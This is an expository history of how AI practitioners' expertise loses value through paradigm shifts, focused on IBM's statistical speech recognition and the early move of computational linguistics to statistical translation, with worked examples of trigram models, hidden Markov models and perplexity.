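# How quickly hands-on AI expertise loses value when methods change

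## What hands-on AI expertise consists of and how it can lose value

Hands-on AI expertise is the skill people gain by building and running a particular kind of artificial intelligence system. Since the 1970s, several branches of AI, including speech recognition, language processing, game playing and computer vision, have replaced their dominant method. Each time, some of that skill stopped being useful and some carried over. Frontier builders, the people who train the most capable systems today, often speak about what later systems will do. Those systems may differ a good deal from the large language models they know, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. How much anyone can learn from these builders about future systems depends on what their skill consists of, because some parts may lose value sooner than others.

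### From written rules to learned features

Rule-based systems and machine learning are two ways to build a spam filter. In a rule-based system, the oldest way, a programmer writes conditions (if the message offers a prize and the sender is unknown, reject it) and the computer applies them. In machine learning, the programmer instead supplies training data, which here are messages that people have already sorted into spam and not spam, and an algorithm works out a decision procedure from them.

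The spam example comes from Domingos's 2012 guide for practitioners, *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*. The algorithm receives each message as a list of features, or measured properties. His version has one feature per dictionary word, set to 1 if the word appears and 0 if it does not. A dictionary of 100,000 words allows 2^100,000 different inputs, so a new message will almost never match a training example. The filter's builder therefore has to check it on test data, messages not used in training. As an example of what practitioners call overfitting, Domingos describes a classifier that gets 100% of the training data right but only 50% of the test data, when the same algorithm could have produced one that got 75% of both right.

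A benchmark gives a whole field the same test data and the same way of scoring, so that rival groups can compare results. Language processing once had no benchmarks. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers in the field for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, and the senior ones remembered a small community in which a striking demonstration counted as success. The Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammatical structure marked, appeared in 1993, and groups began competing to raise their scores on it.

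A neural network is a model made of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its incoming signals, giving some connections more weight than others, and passes a result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the final output matches the examples. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) recounts that early language systems never had enough training data, so engineers used their knowledge of language to choose features, the properties of a text to measure. The main change for engineers was that neural networks learn such features during training.

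### Four kinds of knowledge

Domingos wrote his guide because successful machine learning required a good deal of "black art" that textbooks left out. That art has at least four parts.

The narrowest kind of expertise is knowledge of a particular system, including its rules, features and tricks. An engineer who maintains a spam filter might know that the rule against the word "lottery" needs an exception because one customer runs a lottery. That knowledge is useful until the company replaces the filter.

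Knowledge of a method means knowing how to get good results from a way of building systems, whatever the application. For example, Domingos generated artificial data in which the right answer always followed from a set of if-then rules, then compared a program designed to learn rules with naive Bayes, a crude statistical method. With up to 1,000 examples, naive Bayes was more accurate, although its assumptions about the data were wrong. Someone who knows this will choose the cruder method when examples are scarce. This knowledge applies to both spam filtering and medical records, but it helps only while people are still choosing between such methods.

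Hands-on expertise also includes knowledge of the problem, which covers the data, how to evaluate a system and which failures to expect. Someone building a spam filter, for example, needs to know that spammers change their wording once a filter catches them, and that losing a genuine message is usually worse than letting an advertisement through. Domingos advises anyone who hires a person to build a classifier to hold back some of the data and test the classifier on it, which applies however the classifier works inside.

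General research skill is broader still. It includes distrusting a result that somebody picked as the best of many. Domingos imagines 1,000 investment funds, each with an even chance of beating the market in any year. The chance that at least one beats it ten years running, by luck alone, is about 62%. Luck can mislead a researcher in the same way when they try a thousand variants of any program and report the best one.

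Real work mixes these kinds of knowledge. Designing features, which Domingos thought took most of the effort in a typical project, required knowledge of both the problem and the method, and it produced many details specific to one system. So when a field stops designing features by hand, it is not obvious how much of a person's expertise has lost its value, and counting the discarded features would exaggerate the loss.

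### Paradigm shifts, strict and loose

People in AI usually call a change of method a paradigm shift, a phrase that goes back to the 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* by the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, Kuhn held that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", solving puzzles within a shared framework of theories, instruments, techniques and values. Their training commits them to that framework. They learn it largely from exemplars, admired past solutions such as Ptolemy's computations of planetary positions, and they ignore or explain away results that do not fit. If enough troublesome results accumulate, scientists lose confidence in the framework and a rival may replace it.

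Kuhn added two claims that bear on expertise. He held that successive frameworks are incommensurable, meaning that no common measure exists for comparing them. He also held that in a revolution, the new theory has to keep nearly all of the old one's power to solve quantitative problems but may lose some of its explanations, which philosophers call Kuhn-loss.

AI fits the strict sense of "paradigm shift" poorly. Routledge's encyclopedia entry on Kuhn points out that he was describing the natural sciences. Hall, Jurafsky and Manning, in *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models* (2008), add that he meant his model only for very large shifts. The researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed used the phrase for changes that happen every few years. Liu and colleagues count four paradigms in language processing alone and distinguish them by what the engineer has to design: the features,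 the structure of the network, the training objective, or the prompt, which is the text that gives a language model its task.

That looser usage suits a study of expertise better than Kuhn's. A paradigm shift here is a change in a field's dominant method that alters what its practitioners must know. It requires neither a crisis nor incommensurability. People who accept the same benchmark have the kind of common measure Kuhn thought was missing. Kuhn-loss can still occur, however. A filter with learned features may catch more spam than a list of rules did, but its owner may no longer be able to tell a customer why a message disappeared.

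### Three ways of losing value

Knowledge can turn out to be false. Domingos wrote in 2012 that there was "no replacement for the smarts you put into feature engineering". This was an expert's considered view of the methods of his day, and many would have agreed with him, but for language it did not last the decade.

Knowledge can also stay true but stop being useful for improving systems. A phonetician's description of the human vocal tract is as accurate now as it was in 1970, but adding it to a speech recognizer may no longer make the recognizer better.

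Expertise can also lose value when a machine starts to do the expert's work. Engineers once chose the features that language programs used, such as a word's part of speech or the length of a sentence. These were good measurements, but employers had less reason to pay people to find them once neural networks began to find useful features themselves.

These losses have different consequences for anyone deciding whom to believe. An expert whose beliefs have become false will unintentionally mislead people. A phonetician whose facts no longer help a speech recognizer can still correctly identify its errors, and an engineer whose old task a network now performs may be the best person to check the network's work. One shift can cause all of these losses at once. When machines took over the work of designing features from people, the old measurements remained accurate, but the belief that nothing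 could replace the craft proved wrong.

Studies of citations draw similar distinctions. *Science of science* (2022), a review of citation models, lists several reasons why researchers stop citing a work. Newer work may have replaced it, it may belong to an abandoned paradigm, or it may have become common knowledge, as with the Nash equilibrium in game theory, which people mention without citing Nash. Citation counts can therefore look much the same for fully accepted knowledge as for abandoned knowledge. Keeping training and test data apart has similarly become common knowledge in machine learning, though Domingos recalls that few people appreciated the need for it in the field's early days.

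### Domain specialists and system builders

The history of AI includes two kinds of displaced expert, which popular accounts tend to treat as one. Domain specialists, such as linguists, phoneticians and chess grandmasters, know the subject a system deals with. System builders know how to make a program perform well. Domingos treats them as separate professions and recommends that they work closely together.

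When a field stops using hand-written grammar, a linguist loses her role in building software but keeps her knowledge of linguistics. Colleagues attribute the best-known quip in this history to Frederick Jelinek of IBM, who reportedly said that his speech recognizer improved whenever a linguist left. The quip is about domain specialists, as is much of the argument that AI researchers call the bitter lesson. Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that, in the long run, general methods that exploit growing computation, above all search and learning, beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. He held that building in such knowledge helps at first, but that progress then levels off. Critics dispute how well this explains the individual cases.

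Frontier builders already work with a general method, and their expertise is mostly in making it perform, so their position differs from the linguist's. The closer precedents are engineers whose own method lost, such as those who wrote rules or designed features. Some people were both specialists and builders, particularly in the early decades, which makes the historical record harder to interpret. One researcher whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed described peers from linguistics departments who left language processing because the focus on machine learning alienated them. Their departure is some evidence of the standing of linguistics in the field, but it doesn't show whether their skill at building systems had lost its value.

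### What can be measured

Nobody can measure a person's expertise directly, so historians of AI use proxies. The simplest is the number of years between the first decisive result for a new method and its use by a majority of the field. Choosing both dates takes judgement, because a result often looks decisive only in hindsight and identifying a majority requires deciding what to count.

Researchers usually count papers. Hall and colleagues ran a program on about 12,500 papers from the ACL Anthology, the public archive of computational linguistics, to find groups of words that tend to occur together, such as "probability", "model" and "distribution". Each group represents a topic. The program estimates how much of each paper belongs to each topic, and a topic's share in a given year is the average over that year's papers. If one paper is 60% about probabilistic models and another is 20%, the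 topic's share across the two is 40%. This measures what people wrote about, which is close but not identical to what they worked on.

Citations are a cruder measure. In 2021, 46.7% of the papers in the same archive cited BERT, a language model from Google whose paper had appeared in 2019. Gururaja and colleagues found no earlier concentration this high on a single method; only two other papers had ever passed 20% in one year. Even BERT fell short of half, and they caution that not everyone who cites it uses it. A majority test is therefore reasonable for a family of methods but hardly ever for one system.

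Growth in the number of researchers distorts all such figures. The archive had 715 distinct authors in 1980 and 17,829 in 2022. When a field grows 25-fold, a new method can come to dominate the literature even if no older researcher changes methods.

The same problem affects attempts to give knowledge a half-life. Suppose the number of citations in this year's papers is multiplied by a factor *a* for each additional year of the cited work's age. The apparent half-life is then log(½)/log *a*. But if the literature grows by a factor *g* each year, there are fewer older papers to cite, and the corrected half-life is log(½)/(log *a* + log *g*). With *a* at 0.8 and *g* at 1.1, the apparent half-life is 3.1 years and the corrected one is 5.4. Line (1970) warned in *The 'Half-Life' of Periodical Literature* that published half-lives varied widely and that many did not hold outside the sample they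 came from.

With that caution, computer science does seem to move fast. *Scientometric engineering* (2021) studied preprints from 2010 to 2019 and found that knowledge at the research front of computer science went out of date faster as the number of papers grew. Mathematics papers kept more of their citations, which settled at roughly half the peak rate after 2013.

*Towards a Computational History of the ACL* (Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky, 2012) instead tracks people, dividing the number of authors active in both of two consecutive three-year periods by the number active in either. The paper also reports that, of the 50 most prolific authors who first published in the archive in 1989, 25 were speech recognition researchers. Sixteen of these never published at the field's conferences again after a series of government-sponsored evaluations ended. The other nine stayed, mainly by moving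 towards language processing.

The sixteen probably did not leave because of a paradigm shift. Speech researchers brought in the statistical methods that were becoming dominant in computational linguistics. Anderson and colleagues link these researchers' arrival and departure to funding. Authors who stop appearing in one archive may also be publishing successfully in another.

Pay is also a poor guide to whether a skill has lost value. In 2010 Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, announced that the company would not support Adobe Flash, a popular toolset for making internet applications, and use of Flash collapsed. Horton and Tambe (2020) found in *The Death of a Technical Skill* that hourly wages for Flash work did not fall. Specialists left about as fast as the jobs disappeared, especially those who were younger, less specialized or had another skill to fall back on, and newcomers stayed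 away. In the published version (2025), they explain that specialists left so quickly because Flash jobs suddenly no longer offered the prospect of learning something with a future, which had been part of the reward.

Those who remained were fewer and older. Horton and Tambe note that older workers care less about a skill's future value because they have fewer working years left. People who still practise an old method some years after a shift are therefore a poor sample of those who once knew it. Interviews with a field's current members have the opposite bias. Gururaja and colleagues acknowledge that the 26 researchers they interviewed had succeeded and stayed in the field.

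## Speech recognition at IBM, where statistics displaced linguists' rules

The quip about departing linguists comes from speech recognition, the task of turning recorded speech into text. Speakers leave no gaps between words, and the same word sounds different depending on who says it, how fast, and which words surround it. Spicer (2021), in *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*, describes two early ways of handling this. Some systems stored a recording of each word and stretched or squeezed it to fit new speech. Others ranked their guesses using rules based on what linguists knew about sounds, words and grammar.

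### The ARPA project and its winner

In 1971 the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Defense Department, began a five-year project on understanding speech. Its planners, led by the AI researcher Allen Newell, wanted a system that could follow connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) reports that the planners recommended using six levels of knowledge, from the acoustics of the signal to the meaning of the sentence.

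Carnegie Mellon University's Hearsay systems followed that advice closely. In Hearsay-II, each kind of knowledge had its own program module, which posted guesses on a shared "blackboard" where other modules could extend or reject them. One test sentence was "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", a question about a collection of documents. Once the system had found "are", the grammar module listed 292 words that could come next, and a module that compared pronunciations with the sound rejected 277 of them. Of the rest, "Reddy" scored highest at 85, ahead of the correct word "any" at 65. The system recovered because it had also worked backwards from the end of the sentence and found "by Feigenbaum and Feldman", which "any" joined to "are" to form a grammatical question. Hearsay-II's builders had no general rule for combining scores from different modules, so they used ad hoc formulas.

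James Baker, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, replaced the separate modules with a single network in his Dragon system. The network held both pronunciation and grammar, and each path through it was one way of pronouncing one legal sentence. Dragon attached probabilities to the steps and searched all the paths in parallel for the best match. Raj Reddy, who led the Carnegie Mellon group, reports in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that Dragon, first demonstrated in April 1974, got 51% of sentences wrong over a range of tasks. The first Hearsay got 69% wrong, but ran five to ten times faster.

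Frederick Jelinek, who ran IBM's rival group, called Dragon "clearly the best" of the ARPA recognizers in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, the text of a 2009 speech. He ranked Harpy, by another Carnegie Mellon student, Bruce Lowerre, second. Harpy did best in the project's own tests, and Spicer names it as the winner, but Dragon was not in the final comparison. In September 1976 Harpy became the first system to meet the project's targets, with 3% of words wrong and 5% of sentences misunderstood on a 1,011-word task. Hearsay-II misunderstood between 9% and 16% of sentences in various tests on that task. Two systems from other laboratories misunderstood 56% and 76%, though their grammars allowed many more words at each point.

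Neither Reddy nor Jelinek was neutral, since Reddy had worked on Harpy and Jelinek had persuaded IBM to hire Baker. But Harpy's figures met a target that ARPA had set five years earlier, and no comparable results support Dragon. Jelinek's ranking makes more sense as a judgement about which idea was more promising.

Harpy took its single network from Dragon but dropped the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and people wrote its grammar and pronunciations by hand. Its main novelty was beam search. At each step the program kept only the paths whose scores were close to the best so far, so it typically had to match only about 3% of the network against the sound. Harpy's success is therefore weak evidence that statistics beat rules in 1976. It better supports the value of search, because a simple search through one large network outdid Hearsay-II's elaborate system of cooperating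 modules on the same task. At the time, Reddy instead saw speech as one of the few areas of AI where adding knowledge had made a system both faster and more accurate.

### A speech group with few speech experts

IBM went to the ARPA meetings but did not compete. It had begun its own speech research in early 1972 for a commercial reason. Managers feared that computers would soon be fast enough for every existing use, and they expected speech recognition to need a lot of computing power.

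Jelinek, a professor at Cornell, arrived that year for a summer job and stayed to run the group. By his account, only four of its early members knew anything about speech. He and his colleague Lalit Bahl had written their doctoral theses on information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels, and Robert Mercer was a newly graduated physicist. IBM's management assumed that such a group would need linguists and lent it Fred Damerau, Stan Petrick and Jane Robinson, who returned to their old department around 1978.

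Jelinek had nearly become a linguist himself. As a student at MIT he sat in on Noam Chomsky's lectures and wanted to switch to linguistics, but his adviser made him finish his thesis first. He then took a job at Cornell, partly because the linguist Charles Hockett had proposed that they apply information theory to language. By the time Jelinek started, Hockett had lost interest and was composing operas.

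### The noisy channel

The group treated speech recognition as a problem in information theory. A speaker has a string of words, *W*, in mind. Speaking and recording turn it into an acoustic signal, *A*, much as a bad telephone line garbles a message, and the recognizer has to work out the words from the signal. It should choose the *W* with the highest P(*W*|*A*), the probability of those words given that signal.

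Nobody can estimate this probability directly, because almost every recording is new. Bayes' rule, a basic identity of probability, rewrites it in terms of quantities that are easier to estimate:

P(*W*|*A*) = P(*A*|*W*) P(*W*) / P(*A*)

The recognizer compares different sentences for the same recording, so P(*A*) is the same for all of them and cannot affect which comes out highest. Dropping it leaves the noisy-channel formula:

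best *W* = the *W* that maximizes P(*A*|*W*) × P(*W*)

Suppose a clerk at a shipping firm dictates a sentence that could be "the ships are late" or "the chips are late". The sound is 1.5 times as probable if the word was "chips" as it is if the word was "ships". But in the firm's letters, the sentence about ships is four times as probable as the one about chips. Taking both into account, "ships" is 4/1.5, or about 2.7, times as probable as "chips".

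The formula provided a principled way to weigh evidence from sound against evidence from language, which Hearsay-II's builders had lacked. It also let one team improve P(*A*|*W*), the acoustic model, with recordings while another improved P(*W*), the language model, with only text. Jelinek credits IBM with coining both terms.

### Hidden Markov models of sound

For the acoustic model, IBM's group first reduced each hundredth of a second of sound to one of 200 symbols. The group then needed the probability that a given word would produce a given string of symbols.

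A hidden Markov model consists of states that nobody observes directly. The model moves from one state to the next with certain probabilities, and each state produces visible symbols with other probabilities. In the word "table", one state might stand for the vowel. At each step, which lasts a hundredth of a second, the model emits a symbol typical of that vowel, then either stays in the state or moves on to the "b". If the probability of staying is 0.9, the model remains in the vowel for an average of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 steps, or a tenth of a second. A drawled vowel corresponds to a longer, less probable path through the same model.

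The recognizer has to find the most probable path without trying them all. In the notation of Picone (1990), in *Continuous Speech Recognition Using Hidden Markov Models*, *a*ᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j*, and *b*ⱼ(*O*ₜ) is the probability that state *j* produces the symbol observed at time *t*. The score of the best path that ends in state *j* at time *t* is then:

δₜ(*j*) = maxᵢ [δₜ₋₁(*i*) × *a*ᵢⱼ] × *b*ⱼ(*O*ₜ)

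The program keeps only the best path to each state, since a worse path to the same state can never turn out better later. With this procedure, called the Viterbi algorithm, computation grows in proportion to the length of the recording, even though the number of possible paths grows exponentially.

Hidden Markov models appealed to system builders mainly because they could be trained. In the older template systems, engineers had to invent penalties for stretching a word too far, and Picone notes that no method existed for finding the best ones. With a hidden Markov model, an algorithm adjusts the probabilities to fit a set of recordings as closely as it can, so nobody has to specify how long a vowel lasts. People still choose the states and the permitted moves between them by hand.

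### Trigrams

IBM's early experiments used sentences from an artificial grammar, so the group knew the exact probability of every sentence. Around 1978 it moved on to real English, with a 5,000-word vocabulary and sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, and now had to estimate each sentence's probability, P(*W*). Petrick, one of the linguists on loan, had told his colleagues, "Don't worry, I will just make a little grammar." He never did, and the remark became a standing joke in the group.

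John Cocke, a computer designer at IBM, suggested using trigrams, or sequences of three words. A trigram model estimates the probability of each word from only the two words before it. The obvious estimate is the relative frequency, which is the number of times the three words occur together in a body of text divided by the number of times the first two do. But much of what people say contains some trigram that isn't in the text. The estimated probability of that trigram, and therefore of the whole sentence, is then zero, so the recognizer is bound to make a mistake.

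The group's remedy was to mix the trigram frequency with the frequencies for pairs of words and for single words:

P(*w*₃|*w*₁,*w*₂) = λ₃ *f*(*w*₃|*w*₁,*w*₂) + λ₂ *f*(*w*₃|*w*₂) + λ₁ *f*(*w*₃)

The weights λ add up to 1. In an invented text of 10,000 words, "meeting on" occurs 20 times, and "Friday" follows it 5 times. "On" occurs 200 times, and "Friday" follows it 12 times. "Friday" occurs 40 times in all. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the probability of "Friday" after "meeting on" is 0.6 × 5/20 + 0.3 × 12/200 + 0.1 × 40/10,000 = 0.1684.

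"Meeting on Tuesday" never occurs in the text, but "on Tuesday" occurs 10 times and "Tuesday" 30 times, so the probability of "Tuesday" after "meeting on" is 0 + 0.3 × 10/200 + 0.1 × 30/10,000, or 0.0153. That is far below the probability of "Friday" but well above zero. The word "of" might occur 300 times, ten times as often as "Tuesday", but if it never follows "on", its probability is only 0.1 × 300/10,000, or 0.003.

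The weights have to come from text that was not used for the counts, because the trigram frequencies would always fit the counted text best. Researchers keep training data separate from test data for the same reason.

A trigram model contains no grammar and cannot connect a verb with a subject ten words earlier, so linguists had good reasons to object. Huang and colleagues write that linguists knew even context-free grammars, which are much richer than Markov models, could not represent natural language. Huang and colleagues answer that builders were only using a Markov model to approximate language and did not have to believe that language worked that way. The linguists were right about language, but that did not determine which recognizer would make fewer errors.

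### Perplexity and the difficulty of a task

Error rates mean little without a measure of the task's difficulty. The ARPA groups used the branching factor, the average number of words that the grammar allowed at each point. IBM's group considered this misleading and replaced it with perplexity. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power *H*, where *H* is the entropy of the sentences in the task, −Σ P(*W*) log₂ P(*W*), divided by the average number of words in a sentence. A perplexity of 8 means that the recognizer's choice at each word is, on average, as hard as picking from 8 equally likely words.

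A five-word command might consist of four fixed words followed by one of 32 equally likely ship names. Its average branching factor is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 32)/5 = 7.2. But the whole command carries log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information, or 1 bit per word, so its perplexity is 2¹ = 2. The branching factor makes the task look much harder than it is because it averages in one long list.

Jelinek gives a perplexity of about 7 for IBM's artificial grammar, which generated sentences such as "Some matters survive never between those systems", and 2 for ARPA's task. He may have been thinking of a different grammar for the second figure, because he describes ARPA's task as questions about ships, whereas Harpy and Hearsay-II answered questions about documents. His complaint was still fair, because Harpy had met ARPA's target on a fairly easy task. Hearsay-II's own builders observed that most of the choice in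 their 1,011-word grammar fell at a few points, which made it easier than its branching factor implied.

### How long the change took

Statistical methods spread slowly at first. IBM's group taught them in courses in Italy in 1980, at MIT in 1983 and in Austria in 1986. In 1987 Kai-Fu Lee, a student of Reddy's, combined Dragon's hidden Markov models with Harpy's beam search in Sphinx, which Spicer calls the first system to recognize continuous speech from any speaker without training on that person's voice. The change took about thirteen years if measured from Dragon's demonstration to Sphinx, by which time the old rule-based centre had adopted statistical methods. A laboratory that had favoured rules could still succeed after the change, since Carnegie Mellon produced Sphinx as well as Hearsay, Dragon and Harpy.

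Error rates kept falling for decades without the advances in linguistics that specialists still thought were needed. In his 1990 review of the statistical methods, Picone wrote that spoken language recognition "still awaits more fundamental breakthroughs in linguistics".

### "Every time I fire a linguist"

Jelinek's remark circulates in several versions. Moore (2005), in *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*, reports Jelinek saying that his system got better "every time we fire a phonetician/linguist", and places the remark at a 1985 speech recognition workshop. According to Wikiquote's *Fred Jelinek*, the textbook authors Daniel Jurafsky and James Martin report a milder wording that Jelinek remembered: "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up". He dated it to a workshop in Wayne, Pennsylvania, in December 1988.

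Some references date the Wayne talk to 1998, which must be a misprint, because the workshop took place from 7 to 9 December 1988. A blog tribute published after Jelinek's death, *very sad news* (2010), also lists a May 1996 article in which he discussed the origin of the remark. It is harder to choose between 1985 and 1988. The published proceedings of the 1988 workshop do not contain the remark, and Jelinek may well have used it twice.

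Cox (2010), in *Outsiders' views of the value of linguistics*, a message to a linguistics mailing list, noted that Jelinek had apparently acknowledged the remark in a 2004 talk, with some qualifications, and had traced it to his 1988 paper. In 2005 Jelinek added that he had made the remark but had never fired anyone. That fits the group's history, since its three linguists were on loan and went back to their own department.

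Jelinek maintained that his group had wanted to use linguistics but could not find a way to do it. He said they were "sure" that a grammatical model would beat crude trigrams. They tried adding the parts of speech of the preceding words, which did not help. More elaborate models built with decision trees helped, but not enough to justify the added complexity.

He was speaking in 2009 to computational linguists who were giving him an award, so he had reason to be gracious. The group's actions in 1987 are stronger evidence that it didn't consider grammar useless. It paid researchers at the University of Lancaster to mark the grammatical structure of a large collection of English sentences, hoping to extract a better language model from them.

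### What linguists still supplied

The statistical recognizers depended on some linguistic knowledge, which the quip leaves out. To model the word "table", the computer needed a list of English sounds, called phones, and a lexicon that spelled out the word's pronunciation in them. IBM's list had about 50.

Phoneticians also knew that a sound changes with its neighbours, so IBM's builders gave each phone a separate model for every combination of preceding and following phone. With 50 phones, that made 125,000 models, far too many to train, so they had an algorithm group similar contexts. The new method still used the phoneticians' general observation, but the algorithm now worked out which contexts mattered.

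The other contribution was annotated text, though few of the annotators were linguists. The Lancaster work came out of a project led by two professors, Geoffrey Leech and Geoffrey Sampson. Jelinek's group wanted intelligent native speakers to do the marking and expected their errors to cancel out. Local housewives did most of the marking, under a supervisor who had dropped out of high school. IBM wanted quantity above all, even if quality suffered somewhat. Experts designed the annotation scheme, and people with little formal training could then apply it on a large scale. The same methods later spread to translation and the rest of computational linguistics.

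### Neural networks displace the statistical builders

By the start of this century, the people who built statistical recognizers were the established experts. They knew how to model the sounds of each state as a mixture of bell curves, group phone contexts and smooth trigrams. At a leading speech recognition workshop in 2003, Moore asked participants when most recognizers would no longer use hidden Markov models at all. Just under half of the 222 people present returned the form. Of those, 41% answered "never", and 47% gave that answer for models based on counts of short word sequences, such as trigrams. Among respondents who gave a year, the average was 2029 for hidden Markov models and 2022 for word-count models, though a few answers as late as 2200 raised those averages.

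Deep neural networks, which have many layers, made their first gains over older methods in the acoustic model. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and co-authors from Microsoft, Google and IBM published their combined results with these networks. On recorded telephone conversations, a recognizer using one got 18.5% of words wrong. The older kind of recognizer got 27.4% wrong after training on the same 309 hours of speech, and it needed about 2,000 hours to match the network's accuracy.

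Most of the builders' expertise kept its value after this change. The network replaced the bell curves, but the hidden Markov states stayed, including the grouped phone contexts. Huang and colleagues saw an advantage in combining the two, because researchers could keep using decades of earlier technology directly. The clearest loss was in the design of acoustic features. Engineers had spent about thirty years refining measurements of the sound that suited the bell-curve models, but neural networks worked better with rawer descriptions of the signal, from which they could learn their own measurements.

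The next step, end-to-end networks, removed much more of the older system. A single network learns to turn sound into text, without hidden Markov states, a phone list or a pronunciation lexicon. In 2006, Alex Graves and colleagues had published one way of training such networks that takes into account every possible alignment between a recording and its transcript. OpenAI trained Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of transcribed recordings, mostly gathered from the web. Such networks made IBM's methods for grouping contexts unnecessary, along with the phone sets and lexicons that had been the linguists' last regular contribution to the recognizer.

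Spicer dates human-level performance, an error rate of about 5%, to 2017, but notes that recognizers still struggled with accents and covered only a handful of the world's languages. Specialists had expected it to take longer. When Moore asked them in 2003 when recognizers would equal the average human transcriber, the mean answer was 2039, though one answer of 3827 inflated it, and 19% said "never". They were too optimistic about products. In 1997 they expected, on average, that over half of new PCs would have dictation by 2001, and in 2003 they said 2009.

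Some recent systems, including IBM's Granite Speech models, released in 2025, process sound with a speech network and pass its output to a general large language model, which writes the text. The language model does the job that trigrams once did, but it is trained on vastly more text, and researchers still measure such models by their perplexity. Many neural recognizers also still use beam search, almost fifty years after Harpy. Most of IBM's particular solutions are no longer used, but researchers still pose the problem largely as IBM did.

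Jelinek ended his 2009 speech by saying that speech recognition and translation were far from solved, so new students could join the field without worrying that they would have to find another one in mid-career. Those who joined that year did keep their field, but most of the methods they had studied were obsolete within about a decade.

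## Computational linguistics becomes statistical, 1988 to 2001

In 1987 IBM's speech group began to apply its methods to translation. Over the next dozen years, similar methods took over most of computational linguistics, the field that builds programs to analyse, translate and produce text. Many of the people whose methods were replaced were language specialists who also built systems, so their experience is a better guide to what happens to builders' skills than that of the three linguists on loan to IBM.

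### What a computational linguist knew in 1985

In 1985, a computational linguist's main skill was writing rules. In a unification grammar, each word has a set of properties, and two words or phrases can combine only if their properties are compatible. "Dogs" is plural and "barks" needs a singular subject, so the grammar rejects "dogs barks". "Sheep" has no fixed number, so it can combine with either "sleeps" or "sleep" and takes its number from the verb. The properties came from a lexicon, where somebody had entered each word's part of speech, its forms and, for a verb, the kinds of object it takes.

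Translation needed further rules. A transfer system worked out the grammatical structure of a French sentence, used rules to convert it into an English structure, and produced the English words. One rule might turn "le stylo de ma tante" (the pen of my aunt) into "my aunt's pen". The main alternative, interlingua, put the meaning into a notation that belonged to neither language. Way, in *A critique of Statistical Machine Translation*, describes these as the two main competing approaches of the early 1980s, and Hutchins (1993), in *Latest Developments in Machine Translation Technology*, recalls that approaches from the late 1970s still dominated in 1987.

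Some experts already saw the weakness of rules. Makoto Nagao, a Japanese pioneer of translation from stored examples, told Way that nobody could write a complete and consistent set of rules. Improving a system was also hard, because nobody could be confident which rule to change, or how. Even so, writing rules was still in fashion. In Hall and colleagues' topic counts, work on syntactic structure peaked around 1985 and work on unification around 1990, two years after statistical methods began to rise.

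### From speech to translation

Jelinek and Robert Mercer discussed where else their speech methods might work during after-lunch walks, and settled on translation and the stock market. Jelinek recalls that the group chose French because it is fairly close to English and because Canada's parliament publishes its proceedings, known as Hansard, in both languages. None of them spoke French, so four of them took a two-week course.

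Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, reused the noisy-channel formula from speech recognition, treating a French sentence as a garbled English one. They kept the language model but replaced the acoustic model with a translation model, which scores how likely an English sentence is to come out as the French one. To test the language model alone, they cut 38 short English sentences into words and had a trigram model put the words back in order. It recovered 24 sentences exactly and kept the meaning of another eight. The other six failed, including one that came out as "In our missions research organization has two".

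The translation model was harder to train. A program that compared sentence lengths extracted about three million pairs of matching sentences from Hansard, but nothing in them showed which French word matched which English word. The group could have estimated the probabilities by counting word matches, but it needed the probabilities to guess the matches. So it started with a guess and improved both in turn.

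Two invented sentence pairs show how this works: "the law" with "la loi", and "the queen" with "la reine". The simplest of IBM's models assumes that each French word comes from one English word in the paired sentence. At the start, all three French words are equally probable translations of any English word. The program therefore splits the credit for "la" in the first pair equally between "the" and "law", and does the same for "loi". After both pairs, "the" has a credit of 1 for "la", ½ for "loi" and ½ for "reine". Dividing by the total of 2 gives "la" a probability of 0.5 as the translation of "the". "Law" has a credit of ½ for "la" and ½ for "loi", so each also gets a probability of 0.5.

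In the next round, the program splits the credit in proportion to these new probabilities. "Loi" has a probability of 0.25 given "the" and 0.5 given "law", so "law" now gets two thirds of the credit for it. Repeating the process gives:

| Round | "the" → "la" | "the" → "loi" | "law" → "la" | "law" → "loi" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
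| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

With more rounds, the probabilities of the correct translations approach 1. The program has no dictionary and no grammatical information about articles. It succeeds because "the" and "la" occur in both pairs, which leaves "law" as the best explanation for "loi".

The full model also had probabilities for how far words move and for how many French words each English word produces. From 40,000 real sentence pairs, it learned that "the" usually becomes "le" or "la", and that "not" usually produces two words, since French negatives such as "ne … pas" have two parts. A dictionary would have supplied the same information, as Brown and colleagues admit. But the model also gave "bravo" as the most likely translation of "hear", because English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" where French speakers shout "Bravo!"

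### A hostile review and a hostile audience

The group first described the project in a paper for Coling, a major international conference on computational linguistics, in Budapest in 1988. When they wrote *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1988), they had no translations to show because the project was less than a year old. They called the paper "somewhat speculative" and said they were keeping an open mind about how much grammar they would need.

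One reviewer replied that by 1950 researchers had recognized the statistical approach as mistaken. The reviewer added that "the crude force of computers is not science" and that the paper was beyond the conference's scope.

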